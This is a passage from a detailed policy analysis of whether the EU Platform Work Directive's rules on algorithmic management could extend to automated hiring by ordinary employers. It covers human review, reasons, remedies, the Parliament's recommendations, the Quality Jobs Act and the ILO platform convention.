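A second change could make it harder for applicants to find out what happened. As Turki explains, the Commission's proposal could let employers refuse access requests made for purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. A rejected applicant who asks for her score because she suspects discrimination fits that description. The Council's May draft would instead allow a refusal if the employer can demonstrate an "abusive intention". That is a better test, but its recital gives an intention to "adversely affect a judicial procedure" as an example. Some employers would surely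 cite that example to refuse requests from applicants preparing a lawsuit.

None of this is likely to take effect soon. Members of the Parliament have tabled many amendments. *Ranking* (2026), by the privacy campaign group noyb, analysed over 1,000 on data protection and online privacy alone. Negotiations between the institutions had not begun as of 23 November, according to *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (Duball, 2026). Michael McGrath, the responsible commissioner, hoped the Parliament would settle its position in the first quarter of 2027, while Kai Zenner, an adviser to one of its members, expected the Parliament's talks to run past February.

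### Three people compared

The table shows the legal position in December 2026 in a country that has transposed the directive without adding to it. The courier is not a business user, and software made or supported each decision.

| | Suspended courier | Rejected platform applicant | Rejected applicant to an ordinary employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of the systems | By the first working day, with more detail on request | Before selection begins, in concise form | Only if software alone decides; for high-risk AI, also from December 2027 |
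| Human decision | Always | Only if no GDPR exception applies | Only if no GDPR exception applies |
| Reasons | In writing, by the day the suspension takes effect | On request, if software alone decided; for high-risk AI, more widely from December 2027 at the latest | On request, if software alone decided; for high-risk AI, more widely from December 2027 at the latest |
| Contact person | Yes | No | No |
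| Review deadline | Two weeks for a written reply | None in the directive; under the GDPR, normally one month to act on a request for human intervention | Normally one month to act on a request for human intervention |
| Remedy | Correction of an unlawful decision, or compensation | Complaint to the data protection authority, including about banned data uses or missing notice; compensation for proven damage; discrimination claim | Complaint to the data protection authority; compensation for proven damage; discrimination claim |

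## How each rule would work if applied to hiring

An ordinary employer that screens applicants with software owes them much less than a platform owes a suspended courier. Legislators could close most of that gap by copying the directive's rules into a law for all employers. But a platform suspends relatively few people, and each of them loses existing income, while an employer rejects nearly everyone who applies.

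Some rules would need little change because the directive already applies them to applicants for platform work. An insurer can obey the ban on inferring someone's health or ethnic origin as easily as a delivery platform can. It can also publish the main parameters of its software with the job advert, which takes the same effort for 40 applicants as for 4,000. The insurer could also assess the software's impact before first using it, as the directive requires of platforms, but it would have to consult people outside the company, such as past applicants. The rules on human decisions, review and evaluation are harder to transfer, partly because of the number of applicants.

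### How many applicants an employer rejects

Suppose the insurer advertises 20 jobs for claims handlers and 4,000 people apply. It hires one applicant in 200 and rejects the other 3,980.

That ratio is close to the American average. *The Hire Standard* (2026), a report by the recruitment software company Greenhouse, covers 161.8 million applications to 9,473 companies between January and August 2026 and gives 194 applications per hire. Of every 1,000 applications, 75 reached screening, 32 led to a first interview and 5 ended in a hire. At those rates, the insurer would screen 300 people and interview 128 of them, and the other 3,700 would not reach screening. Gem's *The 2026 recruiting benchmarks report is almost here*, which draws on 165 million applications, also puts the share of applicants hired at 0.5%.

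A typical job attracts far fewer people. Past the Bots' *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (2026) reports that the median filled job in data from Workday, another software company, had 69 applicants, up from 58 a year earlier. Averages are higher because some jobs attract thousands. In the UK, the Institute of Student Employers (ISE, 2026) counted 141 applications per graduate job. The EU's own graduate competition attracted 174,727 people, according to *AD5 Graduates* (2026), a notice from the EU's personnel selection office (EPSO). They were competing for 1,490 places, according to Table.Media's *Administrator competition* (2026).

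A recruiter who spent two minutes on each application could read the 68 unsuccessful ones for the median job in a little over two hours. Doing the same for the EU's graduate competition would take about 5,800 hours.

### A human decision on every rejection

If Article 10(5) applied literally to hiring, a human would have to make each of the insurer's 3,980 decisions. At two minutes per application, that would take about 133 hours, or three and a half weeks for one recruiter. The insurer could instead review only the decisions that applicants ask it to review, or audit a random sample.

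To compare these designs, suppose the software wrongly rejected 200 people by misapplying the insurer's own criteria. Suppose also that a recruiter recognises half of these mistakes in a two-minute review, three-quarters in a five-minute review, and four-fifths in a 20-minute review with the applicant's arguments in front of her. These rates are illustrative.

| Design | Work | Time | Wrong rejections found |
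|---|---|---|---|
| Read every rejected application | 3,980 files at 2 minutes | 133 hours | About 100 of 200 |
| Review the 5% who ask | 199 files at 20 minutes | 66 hours | About 8 of 200 |
| Audit a random sample | 400 files at 5 minutes | 33 hours | About 15 of 200, and perhaps their causes |

Reading every file finds the most individual mistakes, such as a diploma that the software overlooked. It misses a small disadvantage spread across thousands of applicants, because no single file shows it. Recruiters who see the software's score may also follow it, as participants in the hiring experiments often did, so the insurer would have to hide the score to get much value from those 133 hours.

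Review on request lets applicants supply facts that were never in the file, but it misses everyone who does not ask. In the table, wrongly rejected applicants are assumed to ask no more often than others. If they asked three times as often, the review would still find only about 24 of the 200 mistakes.

The audit directly helps only 15 people, but it may help many more if their cases have a common cause. Suppose the software misread the same foreign certificate in 12 of the 15 cases. The insurer could correct the fault and rank all 4,000 applicants again. That might fix about 160 of the 200 mistakes, more than reading every file would. The audit is much less useful if the mistakes have nothing in common. It can also miss rare faults. A fault that affects only ten people has about a 35% chance of not appearing in the sample.

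The insurer could do both the audit and the reviews on request in about 100 hours, which is less than reading everything would take. That total depends on how many people ask for a review. If 10% do, the reviews alone take as long as reading every rejected application.

The 5% is a guess, and the evidence for it is weak. Workable (2026) reported that only 0.1% of candidates using its AI recruiting agent asked for a human, but that figure does not measure how many people want a rejection reviewed. Review requests could also rise quickly. According to Fortune (2026), applicants can buy a tool for about $20 that automatically applies to every job on Greenhouse's platform. A similar tool could request a review of every rejection.

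The case for a human decision is also weaker for most rejections than for suspensions. A rejected applicant keeps whatever income she had and can apply elsewhere. Her loss is greater if many employers use the same software, because the same mistake can then lead each of them to reject her. But a recruiter at one employer can't do much about that, and the software's supplier could help more by correcting the mistake.

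The human decision rule fits a few kinds of rejection better, including rejection for suspected cheating. ISE found that 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct by students during selection, most commonly unauthorised use of AI in interviews and online assessments. Using software to flag an applicant for cheating is much like using it to flag a courier for fraud, because the accusation is specific, the person may be able to disprove it, and it could harm her chances with the same employer later. If the insurer's software flagged 80 of the 4,000 applicants, a recruiter could spend 20 minutes on each case and finish in about 27 hours.

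The applicant should also be able to respond, because recruiters mistake real candidates for AI too. *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'* (Cawley, 2026) reports a survey in which 90% of recruiters admitted turning candidates away because of this mistake.

A human should also decide whether to withdraw a job offer, for example after an automated background check. The applicant may already have resigned from her old job, so she could be left without an income, much like a suspended courier.

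### An applicant ranked 900th

A right to a review requires a decision to review. If the insurer screens the 300 highest-ranked applicants, the person ranked 900th may hear nothing more. *Applicants 'ghosted' as AI floods job market* (Edmunds, 2026) reports research by Employment Hero in New Zealand, in which 44% of the workforce said a company had ghosted them during a job search. If the law gave rights only to applicants whom an employer had "rejected", the insurer could avoid a review by never sending a rejection.

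The EU's selection office, EPSO, uses broader wording. Candidates can request a review of any decision that "affects your progress at any stage of the selection procedure" if they believe there was a material error or a breach of the competition's rules. This covers early stages as well as the final result, but it still requires a decision, so a private employer could argue that it decided to screen 300 applicants and made no decision about the 900th applicant.

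"Not advanced" would be better wording, because it describes what happened to the applicant, whatever the employer decided. The law would still need to set a date when an applicant counts as not advanced, since the insurer might return to the list a month later. It could treat her as not advanced once the employer has moved other people to the next stage and two weeks have passed without her joining them, or once the employer has filled or closed the vacancy.

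| Situation | Covered by "rejected"? | Covered by "not advanced"? |
|---|---|---|
| Software filters out an applicant without a licence and sends her an email | Yes | Yes |
| Software ranks her 900th, and nobody opens her file or writes to her | Disputed | Yes, after two weeks |
| She is 301st and on a waiting list | No | Yes, after two weeks, although the employer may still call her |
| The employer cancels the vacancy before screening anybody | Disputed | Yes, although the software did her no harm |
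| A recruiter searches a CV database, and the software never shows her profile | No | No, because she never applied |

The waiting list is manageable, because the insurer can explain that she is still under consideration. If a vacancy is cancelled, the law could require the employer only to tell applicants about the cancellation. Some adverts never lead to a decision. According to Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026), Greenhouse's data suggest that companies are not actively trying to fill 18% to 22% of advertised jobs. The law would therefore need a final deadline, such as 60 days after the application, so that an employer could not postpone the applicant's rights by leaving an advert open indefinitely.

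The most serious gap is in database searches. A person whom a search leaves out sees only that no work arrives, as with the gradual loss of orders that Wang describes on freelance marketplaces. An individual review cannot help someone who does not know that a search took place, so only an evaluation of the search software would find this kind of exclusion.

For people who did apply, a review of a ranking has to consider both the score and the cut-off. Suppose the software missed two years of an applicant's experience and ranked her 900th. If the correct score would move her to 700th, she would still have been far below the 300 people the insurer screened. If it would move her to 250th, the mistake kept her from the next stage. The insurer can check this quickly if it records each applicant's data, score and rank, along with the cut-off and the software version used.

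### Reasons and a reply within two weeks

Writing 3,980 explanations by hand would take longer than reading the applications. The insurer would have to generate them automatically, which is reasonable as long as they are specific. For example, it could tell the applicant that the software ranked her 900th, that recruiters considered the first 300, and that her lack of experience with motor claims lowered her rank most. The recruiters who audit the 400 rejections could check whether the explanations in those files are correct.

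Explanations could help applicants game the software, for example by adding motor claims experience they don't have to their next CV. But the insurer has to verify important details before it hires anyone, and honest applicants would learn which experience to gain or describe more clearly.

Two weeks is a workable deadline for replying to the 199 people who ask, because the reviews would take 66 hours, almost one recruiter's full working time over two weeks. If 5% of the unsuccessful candidates in the EU's graduate competition asked for a review at once, answering the roughly 8,700 requests in two weeks would take about 38 full-time reviewers.

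Such reviews can be slow, even in the EU's own hiring. In *Requests for Review*, the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO) tells candidates that it has no legal deadline and typically replies within two to six months. Requests increased almost tenfold in some competitions, as more candidates reached the final stages and received detailed results at the same time. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman welcomes EU personnel office's commitment to improve how it handles requests* (2026) describes an inquiry that found inconsistent replies to one unsuccessful candidate and no clear sign that EPSO had reviewed its initial decisions. EPSO promised to tell candidates whether the selection board had reviewed their performance and, if not, why.

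To limit its workload, the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO) does not treat a message as a request for review if the candidate contests her marks without supporting arguments, according to the European Ombudsman's report of a meeting with the office. A private employer could use a similar filter, but only after giving applicants specific reasons, because someone who knows only that she was unsuccessful cannot argue that the software misread her experience.

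Whether a reply arrives before the jobs are filled depends mainly on when the employer tells applicants the outcome. US companies in Greenhouse's report took 62 days to fill a job, and HR Dive (2026) cites a figure of 63.5 days from the software company Employ. Suppose the insurer ranks everyone on day 10 and tells the applicants it has not advanced on day 12. If one of them asks for a review on day 15, she gets her reply by day 29, when the insurer is probably still interviewing. If the insurer tells her only after it has filled the jobs on day 62, even an immediate review comes too late. A law should therefore require employers to tell applicants the outcome soon after each stage. The law should still let employers hire while reviews are pending, because a restaurant that needs a waiter by Friday cannot wait two weeks for a review.

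The directive's deadline for correction can pass before the reply is due. This would not work in hiring, where the deadline would have to run from the reply. The duty to correct also covers only infringements of a person's rights. Nobody has a general right to a particular job, so an applicant rejected because of a poor judgement based on accurate data would probably have no remedy.

### Remedies after a wrongful rejection

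A platform can correct a wrongful suspension by reopening the courier's account, but an insurer that wrongly rejected an applicant has no equally simple remedy once it has hired 20 other people.

If the insurer is still interviewing, it can move the applicant to the next stage. This costs little and restores most of the chance she lost. An employer hiring 20 people could also leave one job open until it has answered the requests for review, but an employer hiring one person could not.

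Reopening a completed selection is harder, because the people who got the jobs did nothing wrong. EU courts have dealt with this problem in EU staff cases. Yosu Galocha applied for a job at Fusion for Energy, an EU body. The body had announced an oral and a written test but held only the oral one, and it left him off its lists of suitable candidates. The General Court annulled the lists and the appointments of two people hired from them.

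The body appealed, and Advocate General Bobek (2019), in *Joint undertaking Fusion for Energy v Galocha*, advised the Court of Justice that annulling the appointments went too far. He accepted that the court could annul the lists, since candidates on them had only a chance of a job, but thought the two people with signed contracts had acquired rights. He considered the most suitable alternatives to be damages or a new procedure for the wronged candidate alone. He would treat fraud or discrimination more severely, because either can taint the whole selection. An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court, and private employers have more freedom in hiring than EU bodies do. Still, his reasoning is sensible for private hiring too. An employer should not dismiss a new claims handler because its software misread someone else's CV.

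The insurer could avoid this conflict by promising the applicant a place in the next hiring round, where a recruiter would read the new application without using the software's ranking. This is easy and useful if the company hires claims handlers every few months, but of little use if it hires once every five years or if the applicant has found another job by then.

Compensation for a lost chance works even if the employer never hires again. The clearest example is the Court of Justice's *Commission v Girardot* (2008). Marie-Claude Girardot, a temporary employee of the European Commission, applied for eight permanent posts in 2001. The Commission rejected her without showing that it had properly examined her applications. A lower EU court left the eight successful candidates in their jobs and asked the parties to agree on compensation.

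When Girardot and the Commission could not agree, the court compared what she would have earned in one of the posts over five years with what she actually earned. It multiplied the difference by 0.5, because it thought she had a strong but uncertain chance, and awarded her €92,785. The court rejected Girardot's proposed factor of 0.996 because it was based only on the number of applications she had made. The court also took into account that she could no longer take part in the next round. The Commission, which had offered about €24,000, appealed and lost, as *Temp's claim upheld by ECJ* (2008) reports.

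The same method produces much smaller sums in mass hiring. Suppose a correct score would have put the insurer's applicant among the 300 people it screened. The insurer hired 20 of them, so her chance was about one in 15. If the job would have paid her €6,000 more than she earned during the relevant period, her lost chance was worth about €400, an amount few people would go to court for.

A collective claim could be more worthwhile. If all 200 wrongly rejected people had joined the 300, each of the 500 would have had a 4% chance of a job. Each lost chance would then be worth €240, or €48,000 for all 200 people. That could easily exceed the cost of a 33-hour audit that might have found the fault in time.

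### Oversight and evaluation

The evaluation carried out every two years may transfer to hiring better than individual review, because the employer does not have to repeat it for every applicant and nobody has to complain first. As on a platform, it can also reveal a gap between women and men that a person reviewing one file at a time would miss.

A check every two years would come too late for many applicants, since the insurer might fill the jobs two months after advertising them. The insurer should test the software before using it, and check the results of a large campaign before rejecting anyone. The rule on ongoing oversight by trained staff who can override the software would need few changes. Protection from dismissal would also make sense for a recruiter whose manager thinks she moves too many low-ranked applicants up the list.

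Applicants have no elected representatives, though. Most of the insurer's 4,000 applicants never meet, and they have nothing in common once the selection ends. The works council or union could take part in the evaluation and be consulted before the insurer buys hiring software. But current employees may not share applicants' interests, for example if the software favours people whom employees recommend. A law could also give the results to a national equality body, or let organisations for jobseekers comment on them. Without such a substitute, the insurer would evaluate itself, as a platform without workers' representatives does under the directive.

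Another obstacle is that many employers buy software they cannot inspect. Axios notes that CV filters are often opaque, and that only 21% of surveyed recruiters were "very confident" that their systems were not removing qualified candidates. An employer can test the software from outside, for example by submitting the same 200 applications twice, changing only the names, and comparing the scores. This could show that the software treats certain names differently, but not why, and the result could be out of date within a week if the supplier changes the software.

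The directive keeps a platform responsible when an outside supplier runs its software, and employers should have the same responsibility. An employer chooses the product, the criteria and the cut-off, so it should not be able to blame the supplier for everything. But an employer with 30 staff cannot force a large software company to reveal or change its model, and may only be able to stop using the product.

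The law would therefore have to put some duties directly on the supplier, such as providing the main parameters and usable records, announcing significant changes and correcting faults. An employer with 69 applicants and five places at the next stage has too little data to detect discrimination, since one person more or less from either group would change the result completely. A supplier with a thousand such customers could find the pattern by combining their results. It would also need to check large customers separately, because their criteria may cause problems that do not show up in the average.

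Missing data are harder to replace. Like a platform, an employer may not know people's ethnic origin or disabilities. It may also have deleted rejected applications by the time of the evaluation, but it could calculate the results before deleting the applications and keep only totals for each group.

The employer also never learns how the people it rejected would have done the job. If the software undervalues people who changed careers, the insurer will hire few of them and never discover the mistake. To check, it could interview 40 randomly chosen people from the 3,700 who did not reach screening, without telling the interviewers which candidates these were. The interviews would take 30 hours at 45 minutes each. If four people did well enough for a job offer, the software probably missed many other good candidates, though with so small a sample the number could be anywhere from about 100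 to 900.

### The case against copying the rules

Employers can object that they already struggle with the number of applications. According to Gem, recruiters handle 93% more applications than in 2021, in teams that are 14% smaller. Many of the additional applications are also unsuitable. *Resourcing and talent planning report 2026* (Hogarth and McCartney, 2026), a survey of more than 1,000 British HR professionals, found that 58% of employers received more applications from unsuitable candidates, while only 33% received more from suitable ones. A duty to read every application would therefore make recruiters spend much of their time on people with no realistic chance of being hired.

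This objection is strong against requiring a human decision on every rejection, but weak against the audit. If a recruiter's time costs €40 an hour, reading all the rejected applications costs the insurer about €5,300, or €265 per hire. The audit costs about €1,330, or €67 per hire, which is small compared with a claims handler's salary. The audit would also cause little delay, because four recruiters could finish it in little more than a day.

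Small firms have a better argument. In Greenhouse's data, the smallest companies received 474 applications per hire, compared with 171 at the largest. At two minutes each, reading the rejected applications would take a small company almost 16 hours per hire, and the owner might have to do it herself. A law could let such companies rely on the supplier's evaluation, since they could learn little from their own numbers. But the law should still require them to give reasons and answer requests for review, because an applicant whose CV is misread loses as much at a small company as at a large one.

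Rules that apply only to software could also make hiring worse. The insurer might avoid them by turning the software off, reading the first 300 applications and ignoring the other 3,700. The ignored applicants would have no right to reasons or a review, even though nobody had considered their qualifications. Recruiters can also be prejudiced, so hiring without software would not necessarily be fairer.

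In the Danish data, women were less likely than men to be selected whether or not recruiters used the software's list. The best solution is probably to evaluate the whole selection procedure, whether people or software make the choices. An employer could then keep software that improves its hiring, and would gain nothing by replacing it with an arbitrary cut-off. This would go further than the directive, whose rules depend on the use of automated systems.

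### Which rules could transfer

| Rule in the directive | Use in hiring | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on personal data (Article 7) | Transferable | Nothing of substance |
| Impact assessment (Article 8) | Transferable with changes | Seek views from past applicants or jobseekers' organisations, and require suppliers to provide information |
| Notice before selection (Article 9(5)) | Transferable | Nothing of substance |
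| Oversight by competent, protected staff (Article 10(1) and (2)) | Transferable | Nothing of substance |
| Two-yearly evaluation (Article 10(1)) | Transferable with changes | Test before use and during large campaigns, find a substitute for elected representatives, and share the work with suppliers |
| Duty to change or stop a faulty system (Article 10(3)) | Transferable with changes | Require suppliers to correct faults that employers cannot |
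| Human decision on every rejection (Article 10(5)) | Unsuitable | Keep the rule for accusations of cheating and withdrawn offers |
| Explanation, contact person and written reasons (Article 11(1)) | Transferable with changes | Cover applicants who are "not advanced", and allow automatic but specific reasons |
| Review with a reply in two weeks (Article 11(2)) | Transferable with changes | Inform applicants after each stage, and let employers ask for a supporting argument |
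| Correction within two weeks of the decision (Article 11(3)) | Unsuitable | Count from the reply, and offer a late place in the selection or a human reading in the next round |
| Compensation where correction is impossible (Article 11(3)) | Transferable with changes | Value the lost chance, and allow collective claims |
| Consultation on new systems (Article 13) | Transferable with changes | Consult employees' representatives, and add someone who can speak for applicants |

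## Proposals to extend the rules beyond platforms

No EU law yet requires an ordinary employer to have a human decide on every dismissal, or to answer a rejected applicant within two weeks. The European Parliament has asked for a law that would apply many of the directive's rules to every workplace, and the European Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act that may include some of them.

### What the Parliament asked for

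In *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, a resolution of 17 December 2025, the European Parliament asked the Commission for a proposal on algorithmic management that covers every worker and employer in the EU. The Parliament can't normally propose laws, so it attached recommendations on what the proposal should contain. Andrzej Buła, a Polish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), was responsible for the text.

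The European Parliament adopted the resolution by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions, but the final text no longer specified that the proposal should be for a law. The employment committee had backed a version that did, by 41 votes to 6, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs call for new rules on the use of algorithmic management*. Before the final vote, Buła's own group got the word "legislative" removed, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament called on European Commission for a ‘proposal’*. A "proposal" could be for a non-binding recommendation. But the resolution still cites Article 153(2)(b) of the EU treaty, which gives the power to adopt directives, so the change may matter more politically than legally.

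The recommendations use the directive's definitions of automated systems, so they also cover software that only ranks applicants for a recruiter.

Two of the recommendations clearly protect applicants. An employer would have to tell them about its automated decision-making systems when they apply, and the bans on processing certain data would cover all of recruitment. The recommendation on human decisions is less clear about applicants. Under it, decisions on "the initiation or termination of employment" should "always be taken by a human being" and be subject to human review. The directive's own human decision rule does not cover hiring.

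Rejecting an applicant seems to concern the initiation of employment, because the employer decides not to initiate it. However, the same sentence mentions the "renewal or non-renewal" of a contract, so the Parliament could have mentioned refusals to hire too, but did not. That recommendation also gives the right to request a review to "workers" and does not extend it to candidates.

If an insurer hires 20 people out of 4,000 applicants, a rule that covers only job offers would require a human to make 20 decisions that a manager would have made anyway. If the rule also covered rejections, a human would have to make 3,980 more.

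| | Platform Work Directive | Parliament's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Everyone who works through a platform, with some rules for applicants | Workers as EU labour law defines them, with some rules for applicants |
| Overseers | Competence, training, authority to override, protection from dismissal | The same except for specific protection from dismissal |
| Evaluation of the system | At least every two years | No fixed interval, but workers can request a review if they have a justified concern |
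| Decisions a human must take | Restricting, suspending or terminating an account, or equivalent detriment | Starting, renewing or ending employment, changing pay, disciplinary action |
| Reasons | In writing for serious decisions, by the day they take effect | An oral or written explanation "in reasonable time" |
| Contact person | Yes | In the resolution, but not in the annexed recommendations |
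| Reply to a request for review | Within two weeks | No deadline |

The Parliament therefore copied all three human roles but dropped most of the deadlines. It also excluded the genuinely self-employed, whom the directive protects from decisions made by software alone. For example, a freelance designer ranked by a client's software would gain nothing from the proposal.

The Parliament also recommended protection "at least equivalent" to that of existing EU law, including the directive. The Commission could cite this to restore missing details such as the two-week deadline for replies, but it could also argue that equivalent protection does not require identical deadlines.

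In other places the recommendations go too far. They would require a human decision on "any changes in remuneration". If a warehouse uses a formula to calculate weekly bonuses for 500 employees, and each new amount counts as a change, someone spending two minutes on each would need about 17 hours a week. Checking the formula and explaining bonuses on request would probably be more useful.

The Parliament would also ban any processing of special categories of personal data, such as health data. Read literally, the ban would stop recruitment software from recording that a blind applicant needs a screen reader. The Parliament is very unlikely to have intended this, since the same resolution calls for reasonable accommodation for people with disabilities.

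The proposed consultation requirement may not cover hiring software. It would apply to systems that directly affect workers' pay, evaluation, working arrangements, tasks or working time. Hiring software normally affects none of these for existing staff, so an employer could argue that it may buy such software without consulting anyone. The Parliament also proposed that equality bodies help oversee algorithmic management where appropriate, which could partly make up for this gap.

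### The Quality Jobs Act

The Commission discussed the resolution on 10 March 2026 and welcomed its aims, but did not commit to following the recommendations or to a law on AI at work. A parliamentary source called this "real doublespeak", according to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*.

The Quality Jobs Act is now the most likely route to extending the rules beyond platforms. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced it in September 2025 as a broader initiative on working conditions. Algorithmic management is one of its five areas, alongside health and safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement. The EU treaties require the Commission to consult unions and employers' organisations twice before it proposes labour law. Twelve unions and 22 employers' organisations took part in the first round, and the second ran from 20 July to 28 September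 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026).

The Commission described its aim as making automated decisions "more transparent and human-centred" and protecting employees from excessive monitoring. A "human-centred" rule could require a manager to decide on every dismissal, or only require the employer to name someone employees can email. In this description, the Commission mentioned employees but not job applicants.

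*Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) reports that Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission vice-president responsible, hoped the Commission would adopt the Quality Jobs Act, including a chapter on algorithmic management, in early December. The Commission had not published the act by 5 December, so there are no articles yet to compare with Articles 10 and 11 of the directive. The Commission has also not confirmed whether it will propose one directive or several instruments, according to *The EU Quality Jobs Act* by the law firm DLA Piper.

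The legal basis will matter for applicants. The Commission consulted under the treaty's labour law procedure, and an act based only on the power to regulate working conditions would mainly cover people who already have a job. The Parliament asked the Commission to also use the power to protect personal data, as the directive does for the self-employed. The data protection power could support similar rights for applicants, because an employer that uses software to reject someone has processed that person's data.

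The Commission's adoption of the Quality Jobs Act proposal would only start the legislative process. The Platform Work Directive took five years from the Commission's proposal to the transposition deadline. If the Act includes a directive and takes as long, governments will have until about December 2031 to apply it.

### How common these systems are

The act could affect many employers. Aloisi and De Stefano report that 42% of the small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies in an October 2026 Eurobarometer survey already used AI or algorithmic management, and that 36% named performance monitoring as a current use. Nearly half of the employers distrusted AI for staffing decisions.

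The 42% is a share of companies, not workers, and it combines two technologies. A bakery that writes its adverts with a chatbot may count as an AI user even though no software manages its staff. The 36% may be a share of all the companies surveyed or of just those that use these systems. In the second case, only about 15% of all the companies surveyed monitor performance with them.

This figure is easy to confuse with another 42%, the share of *workers* subject to algorithmic management in EU research cited by ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of ‘algorithmic management’ systems*. The researchers expected that share to reach 55.5% within five years. The European Parliament cites lower figures for specific uses from a 2024 survey of working conditions. A computer program monitors the performance of 26.5% of workers, and a computer system assigns tasks to 27.4%. The estimates vary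 partly because they count different things, but even the lower ones suggest that tens of millions of workers are affected. They provide little evidence about hiring because they mostly cover people who already have jobs.

### Whether existing law is enough

*Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing for members of the Parliament, reports that the EU-level employers' organisation BusinessEurope warned that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness and considers job quality in Europe generally good. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, urged the Parliament to reject Buła's report before the final vote.

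A common argument against a new law is that the GDPR and the AI Act are enough. Both laws overlap with the Parliament's recommendations. The GDPR already restricts fully automated hiring and dismissal, and the AI Act will require competent overseers for high-risk systems. The AI Act's hiring rules apply only from December 2027, so employers can also argue that legislators should first see how well those rules work.

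But some decisions can fall outside both laws. Suppose a warehouse ranks its 200 pickers by speed with a simple formula, and a manager looks at the list and dismisses the slowest ten. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions probably does not apply, because a human decided. The AI Act does not apply either, because a fixed formula written by people is not AI. The pickers may have a claim under national dismissal law, but neither EU law entitles them to an explanation of how the formula affected the decision. Under the directive, a courier who loses her account after a similar ranking can demand written reasons and a review.

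Pape also describes gaps where both laws apply. The AI Act places fewer duties on employers than on the suppliers of AI systems, and the GDPR leaves room for dispute about when an employer may monitor its staff. Aloisi and De Stefano add that a system can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets or unfair shifts.

The slow legislative process also weakens the case for waiting. A directive proposed now might not apply until 2031, so legislators could learn from the first years of the AI Act while they negotiate. The employers' concern about duplication is more convincing. A company should be able to appoint one properly trained overseer under both laws and keep one set of records, and the Parliament itself asked the Commission to avoid overlapping duties.

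Unions want binding rules. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) called for EU legislation on algorithmic management, based on the principle of "human in control", in its January reply to the first consultation. It welcomed the second consultation in July but found the plans not ambitious enough and objected that the Commission often lists non-legislative measures as options, according to a statement republished by industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions. Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026) reports that Susanna Salovaara, who runs the Brussels office of two Finnish union confederations, fears the political climate will weaken the reforms.

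The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body that represents employers, unions and other groups, adopted an opinion on the subject in March. EESC (2026) describes it as a roadmap for using AI to strengthen workers' rights and improve jobs while keeping the digital transition competitive. Employers and unions can support those aims and still disagree about whether a human must take a particular decision.

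### Independent review and collective bargaining

The labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano want the Quality Jobs Act to set common minimum rights for all sectors and technologies. Employers would assess a system's risks before and during its use, and suspend it if it proved harmful. They would remain responsible for software they buy, although suppliers would also be responsible for its faults.

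They also want an enforceable right to *independent* human review, whereas the directive apparently lets the employee who suspended a courier review her own decision. The reviewer could be a colleague from outside the manager's department or someone from outside the company. An outside reviewer would give workers more protection but cost more, especially in hiring. If an outside review costs €200, a company that dismisses five people a year would pay at most €1,000. The insurer would pay almost €40,000 if 199 of its rejected applicants asked for one, or about €2,000 per hire. A colleague who has not seen the first decision would be a more realistic reviewer for most applicants.

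Aloisi and De Stefano consider consultation too weak, because workers have no real influence if they hear about a system only shortly before the employer installs it. They want unions to bargain over whether and how employers introduce such systems. Unlike a consultation, a collective agreement requires the union's consent. An agreement could, for example, require a reviewer from another department and limit how many cases she handles a day.

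An OECD experiment they cite supports part of this argument. In three German firms, consulting workers improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains from the technology. This suggests that worker participation need not reduce such gains, but three firms are a small sample, and the experiment tested consultation, the weaker of the two methods.

Bargaining also requires a union. Many of the small companies in the Eurobarometer survey probably have none, so their employees would still need rights they can use individually. Applicants would need such rights even at a company with a strong union, because they are not yet union members. Aloisi and De Stefano mainly discuss "the jobs they keep", meaning the situation of people who are already employed.

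*Regulating AI at Work* (2026), an Oxford policy brief, focuses on dismissal in its discussion of human decisions. It proposes prohibiting automated termination in all circumstances, which resembles the directive's human decision rule. It also recommends annual impact assessments, while the directive requires an evaluation only every two years.

Not every scholar in the field is sure that people should have a right to a human decision. In *Should we ban automated decision-making?*, Adams-Prassl (2025) wondered "whether such a right should exist at all". He raised this doubt in a letter preparing for an academic discussion, so it is not a worked-out position. It is still notable because EU legislators had adopted several elements of his Oxford team's earlier blueprint in the Platform Work Directive. The doubt seems stronger for hiring than for dismissal, because a quick human approval of each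 rejection may do little to help applicants.

### The international convention on platform work

The *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) would protect platform workers in more countries, but it would not cover ordinary employers. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers all vote, adopted it on 12 June. Delegates approved it by 406 votes to 8, with the United States voting against, according to Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*.

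The convention copies the review role but weakens the other two. When an automated system generates a decision, a worker can ask for:

- a written explanation, if the decision is significant and harms her working arrangements or access to work;
- a review "as appropriate", if the decision withholds money due to her, suspends or deactivates her account, or ends her engagement.

The platform must respond without unreasonable delay and have "appropriate human involvement". The convention does not define this phrase or require a human to decide before a suspension takes effect. If software locks a courier's account, the platform can therefore wait until she complains to review the case. The EU directive makes such an automated lock unlawful. The convention also lacks the directive's two-week deadline, regular evaluations, and rules on the training and protection of overseers.

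Another weakness of the convention is the word "generated". A platform could argue that an employee who clicked "confirm" made the decision herself, and that the courier therefore has no right to an explanation or a review. The directive gives the courier both when software takes *or supports* a decision. A government could prevent that argument by using the directive's wording in its national law.

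Rejected applicants gain little from the convention. It requires a platform to tell workers, before engaging them, that it uses automated systems and how far these affect working conditions or access to work. But it defines a platform worker as somebody "employed or engaged to work", so a rejected applicant probably has no right to an explanation. The phrase "access to work" seems more useful to a courier who already has an account and whose orders suddenly fall from 60 a week to 6.

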